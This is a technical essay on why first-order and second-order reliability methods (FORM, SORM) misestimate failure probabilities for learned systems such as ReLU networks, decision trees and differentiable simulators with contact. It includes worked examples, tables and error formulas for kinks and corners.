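# Nonsmooth and discontinuous limit states in learned systems, and why first-order reliability estimates fail on them

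## The first-order estimate and the conditions it needs

Structural reliability analysis estimates how likely a bridge, a slope or a machine is to fail when its loads and material properties are uncertain. The probabilities of interest are small, often between one in a hundred and one in a hundred million, and checking whether a single design fails can take hours of computing. Estimating these probabilities by running random simulations and counting failures therefore takes a lot of computing. Since the 1970s engineers have relied on a shortcut called the first-order reliability method (FORM). It finds the failure point nearest the centre of the input distribution and replaces the boundary between safe and failing inputs there with a flat plane, for which a one-line formula gives the probability of failure.

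The same question arises for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. For example, the operators of a neural network that steers a vehicle want to know how often uncertain inputs will make it fail. Engineers developed FORM for quantities that vary smoothly, such as the deflection of a beam, but the output of a neural network or a controller that switches between discrete actions can bend sharply, jump, or stay constant over wide ranges of input. The size of the error in the FORM estimate depends on which of the method's conditions this behaviour breaks.

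### From an integral to a distance

Let x be the vector of uncertain inputs and f(x) its probability density. The limit state function g turns the inputs into one number, positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. For a beam, g could be strength minus load; for an automated car, the smallest gap to any other vehicle during a simulated drive. The inputs with g ≤ 0 make up the failure region, and its boundary is the failure surface. The failure probability is the integral of the density over that region:

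P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

The difficulty is that nobody has a map of the region. An engineer learns about it one run of g at a time.

FORM first transforms each independent input xᵢ, with distribution function Fᵢ, into uᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An input at its 97.5th percentile becomes u = 1.96 whatever its original distribution. (Dependent inputs need a more elaborate transformation.) In this standard normal space, all variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the density depends only on the distance from the origin, falling as exp(−|u|²/2). Between distance 4 and distance 5 it drops by a factor of 90. Most of the failure probability should therefore lie in the part of the failure region closest to the origin. The failure point nearest the origin, u\*, is called the design point or most probable failure point,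 and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β.

The "most probable" point has the highest density among failure points in the transformed space, but not necessarily in the original one, as Vořechovský (2022) notes in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*.

For a flat surface β gives the probability exactly. Write g(u) = b + a·u with b > 0, so that failure means a·u ≤ −b. A weighted sum of independent standard normal variables is itself normal, here with mean 0 and standard deviation |a|, and so P = Φ(−b/|a|). But b/|a| is also the distance from the origin to the plane a·u = −b. Hence

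P = Φ(−β),

in any number of dimensions. With β = 4 this comes to 3.17×10⁻⁵, about one failure in 31,600 trials. FORM applies the same formula to surfaces that are not flat, with the tangent plane at u\* standing in for the surface.

### Finding the nearest point

The standard search carries the names of Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. At the current point u it replaces g with its linear approximation, finds the plane on which that approximation equals zero, and moves to the point of the plane nearest the origin. That point lies along the gradient ∇g, which fixes the step:

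new u = [∇g·u − g] ∇g / |∇g|².

For g(u) = 20 − 3u₁ − 4u₂, the gradient is (−3, −4) everywhere and |∇g|² = 25. At the origin the bracket equals 0 − 20 = −20, so the new point is −20 × (−3, −4)/25 = (2.4, 3.2). This point is at distance 4 from the origin, and g there is 20 − 7.2 − 12.8 = 0, so one step has found the failure point nearest the origin. Any other starting point gives the same result. From (5, −1), for example, the bracket is −11 − 9 = −20.

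On a curved surface, the search repeats the step until it converges. Marelli, Schöbi and Sudret (2024), in *UQ[py]Lab user manual Structural reliability (Rare event estimation)*, list the usual tests for stopping: β and u each change by less than about 10⁻³ between steps, and g has fallen to about a millionth of its starting value. A point can pass all of these tests when it is the nearest only within its own neighbourhood, so a closer failure point may still exist. Zhang and Der Kiureghian later refined the search to shorten steps that would overshoot, and their version assumes that g is differentiable everywhere.

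### Sampling around the point found

The point is useful even where the plane is a poor fit. In importance sampling the analyst draws samples from a distribution shifted towards failure and reweights them to undo the shift. The basic version centres a standard normal distribution on u\* and gives each failing sample the weight

w = exp(−u\*·u + β²/2),

which is the ratio of the original density to the shifted one. The sum of these weights over the failing samples, divided by the number of all samples, estimates P.

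For a flat surface at β = 4, plain random sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to reduce the standard error to 10% of the failure probability, while sampling centred on u\*, where half the samples fail, needs about 450.

Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, show the effect on a harder case, a soil slope whose random strength takes 200 standard normal variables to describe. A neural network trained on the equations of soil mechanics computed each slope's factor of safety, the ratio by which its strength could fall before collapse. One of 1,000 random slopes failed, which gave a 95% interval for P of 1.8×10⁻⁴ to 5.6×10⁻³. With 300 shifted samples, of which 128 failed, the estimate was 9.1×10⁻⁴ and the interval 6.5×10⁻⁴ to 1.2×10⁻³. The centre of the shifted distribution was only roughly right, as it came from a slope analysis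 that needed less computation. A rough centre is acceptable because the estimate is unbiased for any centre, and a poor choice only raises its variance.

But unbiasedness does not guarantee that a single run is accurate, because it describes only the average over endlessly many repetitions. A failure region far from the centre contributes to that average through very rare samples with very large weights, and a run of a few hundred samples will usually contain none of them. The analyst then sees a low estimate with small scatter.

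### Why engineers trust it

The first-order estimate is used largely because it needs few runs of the limit state function. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, counts n + 1 runs per search step for n inputs, one for the value and n for the derivatives, so a search with ten inputs and six steps takes 66 runs. The count grows with the number of inputs, but Bourinet, in *Strengths and limits of reliability assessment methods*, notes that it hardly depends on how small the probability is, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many runs for an event ten times as rare. Differentiable models such as neural networks need even less computation, because automatic differentiation gives the whole gradient without n separate runs.

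FORM is also accurate on mildly curved surfaces. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared the index with exact solutions and found extremely good agreement in their test cases. A small example in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) has two correlated inputs and a polynomial limit state function. FORM gave a failure probability of 3.07×10⁻³ after six steps, against 2.87×10⁻³ from ten million random samples. When the input means were moved further from failure, FORM gave 1.83×10⁻⁴ after seven steps, against 1.73×10⁻⁴ from sampling. These errors of 6 or 7% are smaller than most engineers' uncertainty about their input distributions.

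FORM can also do well on a learned model. Robjanghvad and Youwai trained a second network, a neural operator, to predict the factor of safety directly from the strength of the soil. For a weaker version of the slope, FORM on this network gave a failure probability of 0.104, and so did a million random samples of the same network. The agreement was to be expected, because the part of the network that predicts the factor of safety had become, in effect, a linear regression for the logarithm of that factor, so the network satisfied FORM's conditions almost by construction.

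### The premises

As an argument, the step from β to the failure probability rests on five premises:

1. A nearest failure point exists, and it is the only one that matters.
2. The failure surface has a tangent plane there.
3. The surface stays close to that plane over about one unit sideways.
4. Failure fills the space behind the surface.
5. The slope of g leads the search to the point.

The distances in the list follow from where the failure probability is concentrated. Behind a flat surface at β = 4, failing inputs lie on average only 0.23 units beyond the plane, and 99% of the failure probability lies within one unit of it. The plane doesn't restrict the coordinates along it, so each keeps its standard deviation of 1. Most of the failure probability therefore lies in a thin, wide disc against the plane. If failure stops a tenth of a unit behind the surface, most of that disc is safe and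 Φ(−β) is far too high. If failure stops three units behind it, the failure probability is almost unchanged.

Moving a flat surface from β = 4 to β = 3.9 raises the probability by about half, from 3.17×10⁻⁵ to 4.81×10⁻⁵, so a gap of 0.1 between surface and plane is a serious error if it extends across the disc. Curvature opens such gaps gradually. The second-order reliability method (SORM) corrects for curvature by multiplying the FORM estimate by 1/√(1 + βκ) for each sideways direction in which the surface bends away from the origin with curvature κ. For κ = 0.1 and β = 4, the factor is 0.85, which most users would accept. With ten such directions, the combined factor is 0.19 and FORM is about five times too high, so "mildly curved" is a stricter condition in many dimensions than it appears on a two-dimensional drawing.

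Similar conditions appear in large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. For Gaussian inputs, its first-order formula in *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) coincides with FORM. Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020), in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*, state the conditions as formal assumptions. The function that defines the event must be differentiable throughout the extreme region, the length of its gradient must stay above a fixed positive number, and the nearest point must be unique. They show that even under these assumptions, FORM does not become exact as events become ever rarer. The distance to the nearest point determines how fast the logarithm of the probability falls, but the factor in front of the exponential depends on the shape of the surface,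 which FORM does not account for.

In practice, it is hard to check that the nearest point is unique. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung insists that any asymptotically correct method must find all the globally nearest points, and describes the usual precaution of restarting the search several times from random positions. Restarts make it less likely that the search will miss one of these points, but they cannot guarantee that it finds them all.

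### The surface and the function

Only the last premise on the list is about g. The others are about the failure surface and the region behind it, which alone determine P and β. Many different functions can have the same failure surface. For example, strength minus load, the logarithm of the strength-to-load ratio, and one minus load over strength all change sign where strength equals load, provided both are positive.

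An older method linearised g at the mean of the inputs instead of at the failure surface, so its result depended on how g was written. Haukaas (2024), in *Invariance Problem*, applies it to the three formulas just named, with a mean strength of 30 and a mean load of 20, and obtains indices of 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13. Converted with Φ, these give failure probabilities of 12.4%, 17.9% and 12.8% for the same physical problem. Hasofer and Lind (1974), in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format*, removed the discrepancy by defining the index as a distance to the failure surface, which stays the same under any legitimate rewriting of the failure criterion.

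Unlike β and P, the search can depend on which function is used to represent the failure surface. Let h(u) = 4 − 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂, which is the earlier linear example divided by 5. Each function in the table below has the same failure surface as h, so β is 4 and P is 3.17×10⁻⁵ in every row. Each search starts from the origin.

| Limit state function | Length of the first step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
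| h | 4 | The search has arrived |
| h³ | 1.33 | Each step covers a third of the remaining distance; after ten steps the search is at 3.93 |
| tanh(h) | 745 | The computed gradient there is zero, and the next step divides by zero |
| +1 where h > 0, −1 elsewhere | none | The gradient is zero at the start |

In this example, the surface is flat, the nearest point is unique, and every point beyond the surface is a failure, so Φ(−4) is the exact answer. Even with this geometry, the search never reaches the nearest point in two of the four cases. The tanh row closely resembles a machine-learning classifier, whose raw score and the probability computed from it by a squashing function have the same decision boundary but very different slopes far from that boundary.

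Sampling methods guided by the values of g, such as subset simulation, share this dependence. Vořechovský objects that their estimates can also change when g is rewritten without changing the failure set, and calls this obviously wrong.

Problems with the function and problems with the surface also differ in how easy they are to notice. Vrouwenvelder names three ways in which FORM goes wrong: the search does not converge, it converges to a point that is only locally nearest, or it converges but strong nonlinearity makes the estimate inaccurate. An engineer can see that the search has not converged, but may miss the other two problems because the search ends normally and returns a plausible β. A smooth g does not prevent them. Vrouwenvelder points out that a function can have infinitely many continuous derivatives and still behave, for practical purposes, like the minimum of two separate limit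 state functions, each with its own failure mode.

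## How learned systems produce kinks, jumps and flat regions

A function with breaks can also have a perfectly flat failure surface, which is the reverse of Vrouwenvelder's case. The premise of FORM that a learned system violates therefore depends on the kind of irregularity and on whether it touches the failure surface.

### Definitions

A kink is a point where g is continuous but has no gradient, because its slope approaches different values from different sides, as |u₁| does at u₁ = 0. At a jump, g itself approaches different values from different sides. A flat region is an open set on which g is constant, so that the gradient is zero throughout. ("Open" means that the set contains a small ball around each of its points. The gradient is also zero at the top of a smooth hill, but a hilltop is not a flat region.)

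A nonsmooth function can have a smooth failure surface. The failure surface of the earlier linear function h(u) = 4 − 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂ is a plane at distance 4 from the origin. The function max(h, 3h) has the same failure surface, but it has a kink at every point of that plane because its slope triples on the safe side. The first-order estimate Φ(−4) is still exact, and a search from the origin still reaches the plane in one step.

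The limit-state surface of a smooth function can have a corner. The function relu(2 − u₁)² + relu(2 − u₂)², where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0, has a continuous gradient everywhere and equals zero exactly where both inputs are at least 2. This quarter-plane has a right-angled corner at (2, 2), its nearest point to the origin. The gradient must be zero at the corner because, by the implicit function theorem, the surface on which a continuously differentiable function equals zero is smooth wherever the gradient is nonzero. For a smooth function, a zero gradient at u\* is therefore some evidence of a corner. If the function is nonsmooth, the gradient need not shrink near a corner. For example, max(2 − u₁, 2 − u₂) has the same failure region, and its gradient has length 1 right up to the corner.

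A discontinuous limit-state function can still have a smooth failure surface. Suppose a simulator returns h + 1 when h > 0 and −10 when h ≤ 0, where a collision occurs. The output jumps from 1 to −10 across the plane h = 0, but the plane is still at distance 4 from the origin, so Φ(−4) is still the exact failure probability. A search from the origin extrapolates the slope on the safe side, overshoots to distance 5, and stops there because the gradient is zero.

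### ReLU networks

A ReLU network alternates between taking weighted sums and applying relu, a function that passes positive sums on unchanged and returns zero for the rest. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting function is linear in pieces. As long as the same neurons have positive sums, each relu multiplies its sum by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network is a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern of positive sums satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope, a region with flat faces, and the kinks lie on those faces.

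Inside each piece the second derivatives are zero, and the surface bends only at the kinks. SORM therefore computes zero curvature and returns the FORM estimate unchanged, however strongly the surface bends overall. Suppose a ReLU network with small pieces closely reproduces the surface from the previous section that curves by 0.1 in ten directions. The FORM estimate is still about five times too high, but SORM no longer corrects it.

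Wei and colleagues counted the pieces exactly in small trained networks. The table gives their counts for networks with one hidden layer, with each input between −1 and 1.

| Neurons | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43 | 318 | 852 | 2,684 |
| 32 | 218 | 1,864 | 10,663 | 62,027 |
| 64 | 742 | 15,800 | 188,312 | 2,149,855 |

The last count is about a quarter of 8.3 million, the maximum number of pieces that 64 planes can create in a five-dimensional space. It also means the average piece has the volume of a cube with sides of 0.11. FORM requires the surface to stay flat for one unit sideways, and if these inputs were standard normal variables, that distance would span many pieces. But the count does not measure how sharply the surface turns at each kink, and many of the turns may be slight.

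The number of pieces a network can have grows polynomially with its width and exponentially with its depth, according to a 2014 result by Montúfar and colleagues restated in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025). Trained networks stay far below such limits. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that three layers of 32 neurons can break a straight line into at most 33³ = 35,937 pieces. Before training, their networks of this size had only about 1,150 pieces over an entire square. After 50,000 passes through the training data, a network trained on 500 randomly labelled points had 4,229 pieces, while one trained on 10,000 such points, which it failed to fit, had 41. Random labels are an extreme test, but the counts show that the architecture alone does not determine how many kinks a search will meet.

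Exact counts of linear regions are unlikely to be practical for large networks. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which rules out an efficient general algorithm under standard assumptions. They also found six definitions of "linear region" in use. One of their examples, a network with six neurons, has three regions under some definitions and seven under another. The counts differ because a neuron can switch on or off without changing the slope of the output, but only changes of slope affect FORM.

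### A search on two ReLUs

A network with two neurons is enough to mislead the search. Let

g(u) = 4 − relu(u₁) − relu(u₂).

The system fails when the positive parts of the two inputs add up to at least 4. Relu has no slope at zero, so software has to assign one, usually 0, which Wei and colleagues also use. With this value, the search formula gives three different results from three starting points.

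| Start | Gradient there | Search ends at | β | FORM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.3×10⁻³ |
| (1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 3.2×10⁻⁵ |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Nowhere: the step is 0/0 | none | none |

The true failure probability is about 2.4×10⁻³. The first estimate is almost right, and the second is about 75 times too low. Starting from the origin, as analysts usually do, gives no estimate.

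The point (4, 0) passes every convergence test, although nearby failure points such as (3.9, 0.1) are closer to the origin. The search stays at (4, 0) because the software sets the slope of relu(u₂) to 0 there. With a slope of 1, the next step would lead to (2, 2), so an arbitrary convention changes the estimate by a factor of 75. The convention usually does no harm, because the kinks have zero volume and a random input practically never falls on one. This search does land on a kink, because its gradient at (1, −1) has no second component and the second coordinate of its next point is therefore exactly zero.

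Moving the kink off the axis does not fix the search. If relu(u₂ − 0.1) replaces relu(u₂), the search from (1, −1) still stops at (4, 0). The gradient there is now unambiguous and the point is now the nearest to the origin in its neighbourhood, but the estimate is about 60 times too low.

Restarts help in two dimensions but become much less effective as the number of inputs grows, because a start finds the nearest point only if all its coordinates are positive. In the original example, a start drawn from the standard normal distribution has a one in four chance of reaching that point, (2, 2), and there is a 6% chance that ten such starts all miss it. In the same construction with 20 inputs, each start has about a one in a million chance of finding the nearest point.

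Some networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01 instead of zero. This removes the flat quarter-plane, so the search on the original example no longer stalls at the origin and reaches (2, 2) from every start. With the kink at 0.1, however, the search from (1, −1) still stops close to (4, 0), at a second, more distant failure point.

### Trees, decisions and saturated outputs

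A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and returns a constant at the end of each branch, so its output is constant on boxes with sides parallel to the axes and jumps from one box to the next. A random forest averages many trees, which makes the boxes smaller but leaves the gradient at zero wherever it exists. If 100 trees each return "safe" or "failed", the forest returns at most 101 different values. It also turns a slanted failure surface into a staircase, with a corner at every step. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treats forests and ReLU networks together as piecewise-linear models and uses a method that does not need gradients. A gradient search can move on a ReLU network wherever the gradient is nonzero, but it cannot move on a forest.

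Classifiers and many controllers compute a score for each option and pick the highest, an operation called argmax. The choice jumps where the two highest scores tie. In a classifier, the analyst can avoid the jump by defining g as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. This function is continuous, with kinks where the class with the highest other score changes.

The same repair fails for a controller, because its choice affects what happens afterwards. Braking and swerving send a car along different paths even when their scores are equal, so the smallest gap to another vehicle might jump from 3 metres to 0.5 when the controller switches between them. Such a switch can confine failure to a thin strip of inputs. Controllers that act at a threshold, such as an emergency brake, produce jumps in the same way.

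A smooth output can become flat for numerical reasons, as tanh(h) does in the previous section. Many classifiers compute a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from a score z. In single precision, this probability is exactly 1, and its slope exactly 0, once z exceeds about 17. Using the raw score as the limit state function avoids the problem.

### Simulators and safety scores

For a controller, g usually comes from simulating the whole system. The simulation queries the network at every time step, and each query can add kinks. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts the pieces that a ReLU controller passes through during a run, including those crossed between consecutive recorded states. It counts first visits to a piece separately from returns.

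The way a simulator reports failure can create flat regions and jumps even if the physics is smooth. A driving simulator that stops at the first contact records a gap of zero for every crash, mild or severe, so g is flat over the whole failure region. If it reports only a collision flag, g is flat on the safe side too. Some inputs produce no value. Vořechovský gives the example of a structural solver that does not converge for certain combinations of inputs, and his method accepts "no response" as a separate category. An analyst who codes such runs as failures adds a jump at the edge of the solver's working range, and that edge may have nothing to do with the structure's safety.

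A safety score is often a minimum over time, such as the smallest gap during a drive. If the moment of closest approach shifts smoothly as the inputs change, the minimum is smooth too. It has a kink where two moments tie for the smallest gap, say a near miss with a cyclist after 3 seconds and one with a truck after 7. The gradient on either side of the tie describes only one of the two near misses. A simulator that advances in time steps adds a small kink each time the minimum moves from one step to the next.

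The same mathematics applies to structural systems with several failure modes. The system's limit state function is the minimum over the modes if any one mode can cause failure, and the maximum if the system fails only when all the modes occur together. In *Hierarchical Learning-Based System Decomposition for Time-Dependent Structural System Reliability Assessment*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a neural network trained directly on the system's limit state value was less accurate than separate networks for each mode whose outputs were combined by another network. With the combined networks, the mean errors in predicted reliability stayed below 3.1% and 1.23% in two test problems.

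### Gradients through contact

FORM needs gradients, and differentiable simulators return them together with their results, but these simulators have the most trouble with contact between bodies. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three obstacles in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*. First, bodies follow different laws when they separate, stick or slide, which produces kinks at the transitions. Second, the outcome can jump when there is a change in which contacts occur or in what order. Third, some gradients are zero in the physics itself. For example, a ball that ends up at rest on a table lies in the same place whatever height it fell from, so no method of differentiation can recover an effect of height on its final position.

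Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* how misleading such gradients can be. They compared two ways to estimate the slope of an average outcome, one that averages the simulator's gradients and one that uses only function values. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 if θ + w ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, with w normally distributed, so the average is the probability of an event. With a standard deviation of 1, the slope of this average at θ = 0 is 0.40. But every sampled gradient is zero, so the gradient-based estimate is also zero, and the lack of variation between samples makes it look certain.

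Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the gradient estimate correct on average but hardly better in practice. On a ramp of width 0.001, the gradient is 1,000 with probability 0.0004 and zero otherwise, so two-thirds of batches of 1,000 samples contain only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the errors near collisions. But on three standard robot-control tasks, ordinary noise in the gradients was the larger problem, even after they made the contacts 10 times stiffer in one task and 50 times stiffer in another. Weighting the two estimates by their variances at each time step worked well there without any test for jumps. These results are limited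 reassurance for reliability analysis, because training averages over many samples, whereas a FORM search relies on one gradient at one point.

A single gradient can even have the wrong sign. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, simulated a point that moves towards a floor at speed 1, without gravity, and bounces back. From a starting height q it reaches the floor at time q, so its height at a later time T is T − q, which has a slope of −1 with respect to q. A simulator with time step s detects the bounce at some step k out of N and computes a final height of q + (N − 2k)s. Automatic differentiation treats k as fixed and returns a slope of +1. The correct downward trend comes entirely from jumps in the computed height, which drops by 2s each time q grows by s and the bounce moves to the next step.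 A smaller time step makes this sawtooth finer, but each tooth still has a slope of +1. But the computed height is never off by more than 2s, so pass-or-fail results are almost unaffected.

In simulators that model contact as a stiff spring, gradient errors do shrink with the time step. Paulus and colleagues cut these errors by several orders of magnitude, for the same computing time, by shortening the steps only where the motion requires it. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) argues that the additional steps lengthen the chain of derivatives that the simulator multiplies together, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Shorter steps also do not remove flat regions. In a billiard example by Paulus and colleagues, the gradient is zero for every shot that misses the target ball. They add artificial forces between distant bodies, but only in the gradient calculation. This gives the search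 a useful direction, although it is not the gradient of g.

Long simulations can make gradients inaccurate even without contact. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in single and double precision for a falling chain of masses and springs. After 80 time steps the two gradients pointed 38 degrees apart, although rounding had changed the function value by at most two parts in ten thousand. An optimiser can often tolerate such an error because the direction still leads downhill, but a FORM search stops only at a failure point that lies along the computed gradient. On a flat surface at distance 4, a gradient that is consistently 38 degrees off therefore leads the search to a failure point at distance 5.06. The search converges as usual, but its estimate of the failure probability is about 150 times too low.

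## A corner at the nearest failure point

Even if a search finds the nearest failure point u\*, the failure surface may have a corner there and therefore no tangent plane. FORM still returns Φ(−β), the probability of the half-space beyond the plane through u\* perpendicular to the line from the origin. A corner can only make this estimate too high, by anything from a fraction of a percent to many orders of magnitude.

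### Why the error has one sign

Suppose a straight path leaves u\* in direction d and its first stretch lies in the failure region. After a short step s, the squared distance from the origin is

|u\* + sd|² = β² + 2s u\*·d + s²|d|².

If u\*·d were negative, this sum would drop below β² for small s, and the path would contain a failure point closer than the nearest one. So every direction that leads into the failure region has u\*·d ≥ 0 and points into FORM's half-space.

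Near u\*, a failure region with flat sides consists entirely of such straight paths, so this part of it fits inside the half-space. A corner there removes part of the half-space from the failure region and adds nothing outside it. A curved surface is slightly less restricted, because it can bend towards the origin as long as it stays outside the ball of radius β. For example, if every point at distance 4 or more from the origin is a failure, the true probability with two inputs is exp(−8) = 3.4×10⁻⁴, about 11 times the FORM estimate. FORM can also be too low because there are other failure points elsewhere.

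If the whole failure region is convex, it lies within the half-space and Φ(−β) is a strict upper bound. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) assumes convex failure regions for this reason. A trained network's failure region is not guaranteed to be convex, so the bound may not hold.

The result also shows that, with two inputs, a corner can be the nearest point u\* only if the failure region fills an angle of at most 180 degrees there. If either of two failure modes alone causes failure, the region fills more than 180 degrees where their surfaces cross, so the crossing is never the nearest point. The misleading point (4, 0) in the two-ReLU example is a corner of this type, with an angle of 225 degrees. If failure requires both modes, the crossing can be the nearest point.

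### How large the error can get

In a constructed example, an alarm system has n detectors and fails only if all of them miss a hazard. Detector i misses when its noise uᵢ, a standard normal variable independent of the others, is at least 4/√n. The nearest failure point has every coordinate equal to 4/√n, so for any n, β is 4 and FORM gives a failure probability of 3.17×10⁻⁵. The true probability is Φ(−4/√n)ⁿ.

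The last column of the table gives the number of runs that importance sampling centred on u\* needs for a standard error of 10%.

| Detectors | Each misses above | True probability | FORM too high by a factor of | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.17×10⁻⁵ | 1 | 450 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 5.47×10⁻⁶ | 5.8 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.68×10⁻⁷ | 118 | 12,000 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 4.37×10⁻¹⁰ | 72,000 | 830,000 |
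| 16 | 1 | 1.61×10⁻¹³ | 2×10⁸ | 180 million |

The factor by which FORM overestimates the failure probability has no upper limit. Each of the n detectors misses with a probability below one half, so the true probability is below 2⁻ⁿ, while the FORM estimate does not change with n.

An overestimate of failure probability, though conservative, can reverse a comparison between designs. Suppose a rival system has a flat failure surface at β = 4.5, where FORM is exact and gives a failure probability of 3.4×10⁻⁶. By FORM, the rival appears about nine times safer than the system with 16 detectors, but it is actually about 20 million times more likely to fail.

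Importance sampling remains unbiased at a corner, and no weight within the half-space exceeds exp(−β²/2), the value at u\*. Bai and colleagues build their sampling method on this property. But a corner lowers the hit rate, and with 16 detectors only one sample in 65,536 is a failure.

The standard search can also cycle forever when the nearest failure point is a corner. With two detectors, g(u) = max(2.83 − u₁, 2.83 − u₂). From (1, 0), the search moves to (0, 2.83), then to (2.83, 0), then back to (0, 2.83). Both points are safe, and g is 2.83 at each of them. The search can stop only where the gradient lies along the line to the origin, and neither gradient at this corner does. The fault is visible because u keeps changing. But if the stopping test checked only β, the search would stop at the constant value of 2.83 and give a failure probability of 2.3×10⁻³, over 400 times the true value.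 An optimiser that handles both conditions at once, as separate constraints, finds the corner without difficulty.

### When a kink matters

Most kinks in a trained network are presumably gentler than a right angle. If the limit-state surface is u₂ = β + κ|u₁|, with failure above it, the nearest failure point is (0, β), and the surface rises away from FORM's plane with slope κ on both sides.

At sideways position u₁, failure starts κ|u₁| behind the plane. Moving a flat surface back by a small distance δ multiplies its failure probability by about exp(−βδ). The ratio of the true probability to the FORM estimate is therefore about the average of exp(−βκ|u₁|) over a standard normal u₁. With t = βκ, this average is

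truth / FORM ≈ 2 exp(t²/2) Φ(−t).

The effect of a kink thus depends on its slope multiplied by β. For β = 4:

| Slope κ | Surface turns by | t | Ratio by the formula | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1° | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 5.7° | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 11.4° | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 28° | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 53° | 2 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 90° | 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

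A kink lowers the probability by 10% when t reaches about 0.14, a turn of only four degrees at β = 4. At the same β, a right-angled corner between two flat pieces makes FORM too high by less than a factor of six. Very large errors at this β require corners in many directions at once. For example, if the surface rises with slope 0.1 on both sides in each of ten sideways directions, FORM is about 27 times too high.

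An analyst can apply the test to a network by computing one gradient on each side of the kink. The slope on each side is the length of that gradient's component perpendicular to u\* divided by the length of its component along u\*. When the slopes differ, each side contributes half of the formula, exp(t²/2)Φ(−t), with its own value of t.

A kink away from u\* matters less. If the surface is flat up to a sideways distance s and then bends away from the origin, the bend can remove at most a fraction Φ(−s) of the half-space's probability, however sharp it is. This limit is 16% for s = 1 and 2.3% for s = 2.

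### Why second-order corrections don't help

SORM replaces the surface with a parabola at u\*, as *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) describes. Curvature is undefined at a corner, and on a ReLU network SORM gives the same estimate as FORM.

Finite differences estimate curvature from function values a small step h apart. Across a kink they give a nonzero result, but it depends on h. On the surface above, the heights at −h, 0 and h are β + κh, β and β + κh, so the estimated curvature is 2κh/h² = 2κ/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. For β = 4 and κ = 0.1, where the correct factor is 0.73, SORM gives the following results.

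| How the curvature is obtained | Curvature | SORM factor |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation | 0 | 1 |
| Step of 3 | 0.067 | 0.89 |
| Step of 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Step of 0.1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Step of 0.001 | 200 | 0.035 |

A smaller step makes the SORM estimate about 20 times too low here, even though smaller steps normally make derivatives more accurate as long as rounding errors stay small. A step of 1 comes close to the right answer because it measures the surface over the range where most of the failure probability lies. But a step of 1 doesn't work for sharp corners. For the right-angled corner, it gives a factor of 0.33 instead of 0.17.

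FERUM, a structural reliability toolbox, can run SORM by fitting either the curvature at u\* or points on the limit-state surface. The point-fitting version avoids second derivatives, so it handles shallow kinks better, but its result still depends on how far the points are from u\*.

### Formulas for flat-sided regions

A better correction starts from the corner itself. Write each failure point near u\* as u\* + z, where z ranges over a cone C, the set of directions that lead into the failure region. The normal density there is proportional to

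exp(−β²/2) · exp(−u\*·z) · exp(−|z|²/2).

When β is large, the middle factor falls almost to zero before the last one is much below 1. Dropping the last factor leaves the integral of exp(−u\*·z) over the cone, which *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (2026) uses in an appendix to describe Gaussian tails for general cones. The last factor never exceeds 1, so dropping it always gives an overestimate for the cone.

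The integral has a closed form when m flat pieces with linearly independent normals meet at u\*. Let piece i require aᵢ·(u − u\*) ≥ 0, and write u\* = λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ. If all the λᵢ are positive,

P ≈ exp(−β²/2) / [(2π)^(m/2) · √det G · λ₁λ₂⋯λₘ],

where G is the table of products aᵢ·aⱼ. With m = 1, this reduces to a standard approximation for Φ(−β) that is 6% too high at β = 4. The general version goes back to Savage (1962), in *Mill's Ratio for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, and *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016) states it for correlated variables.

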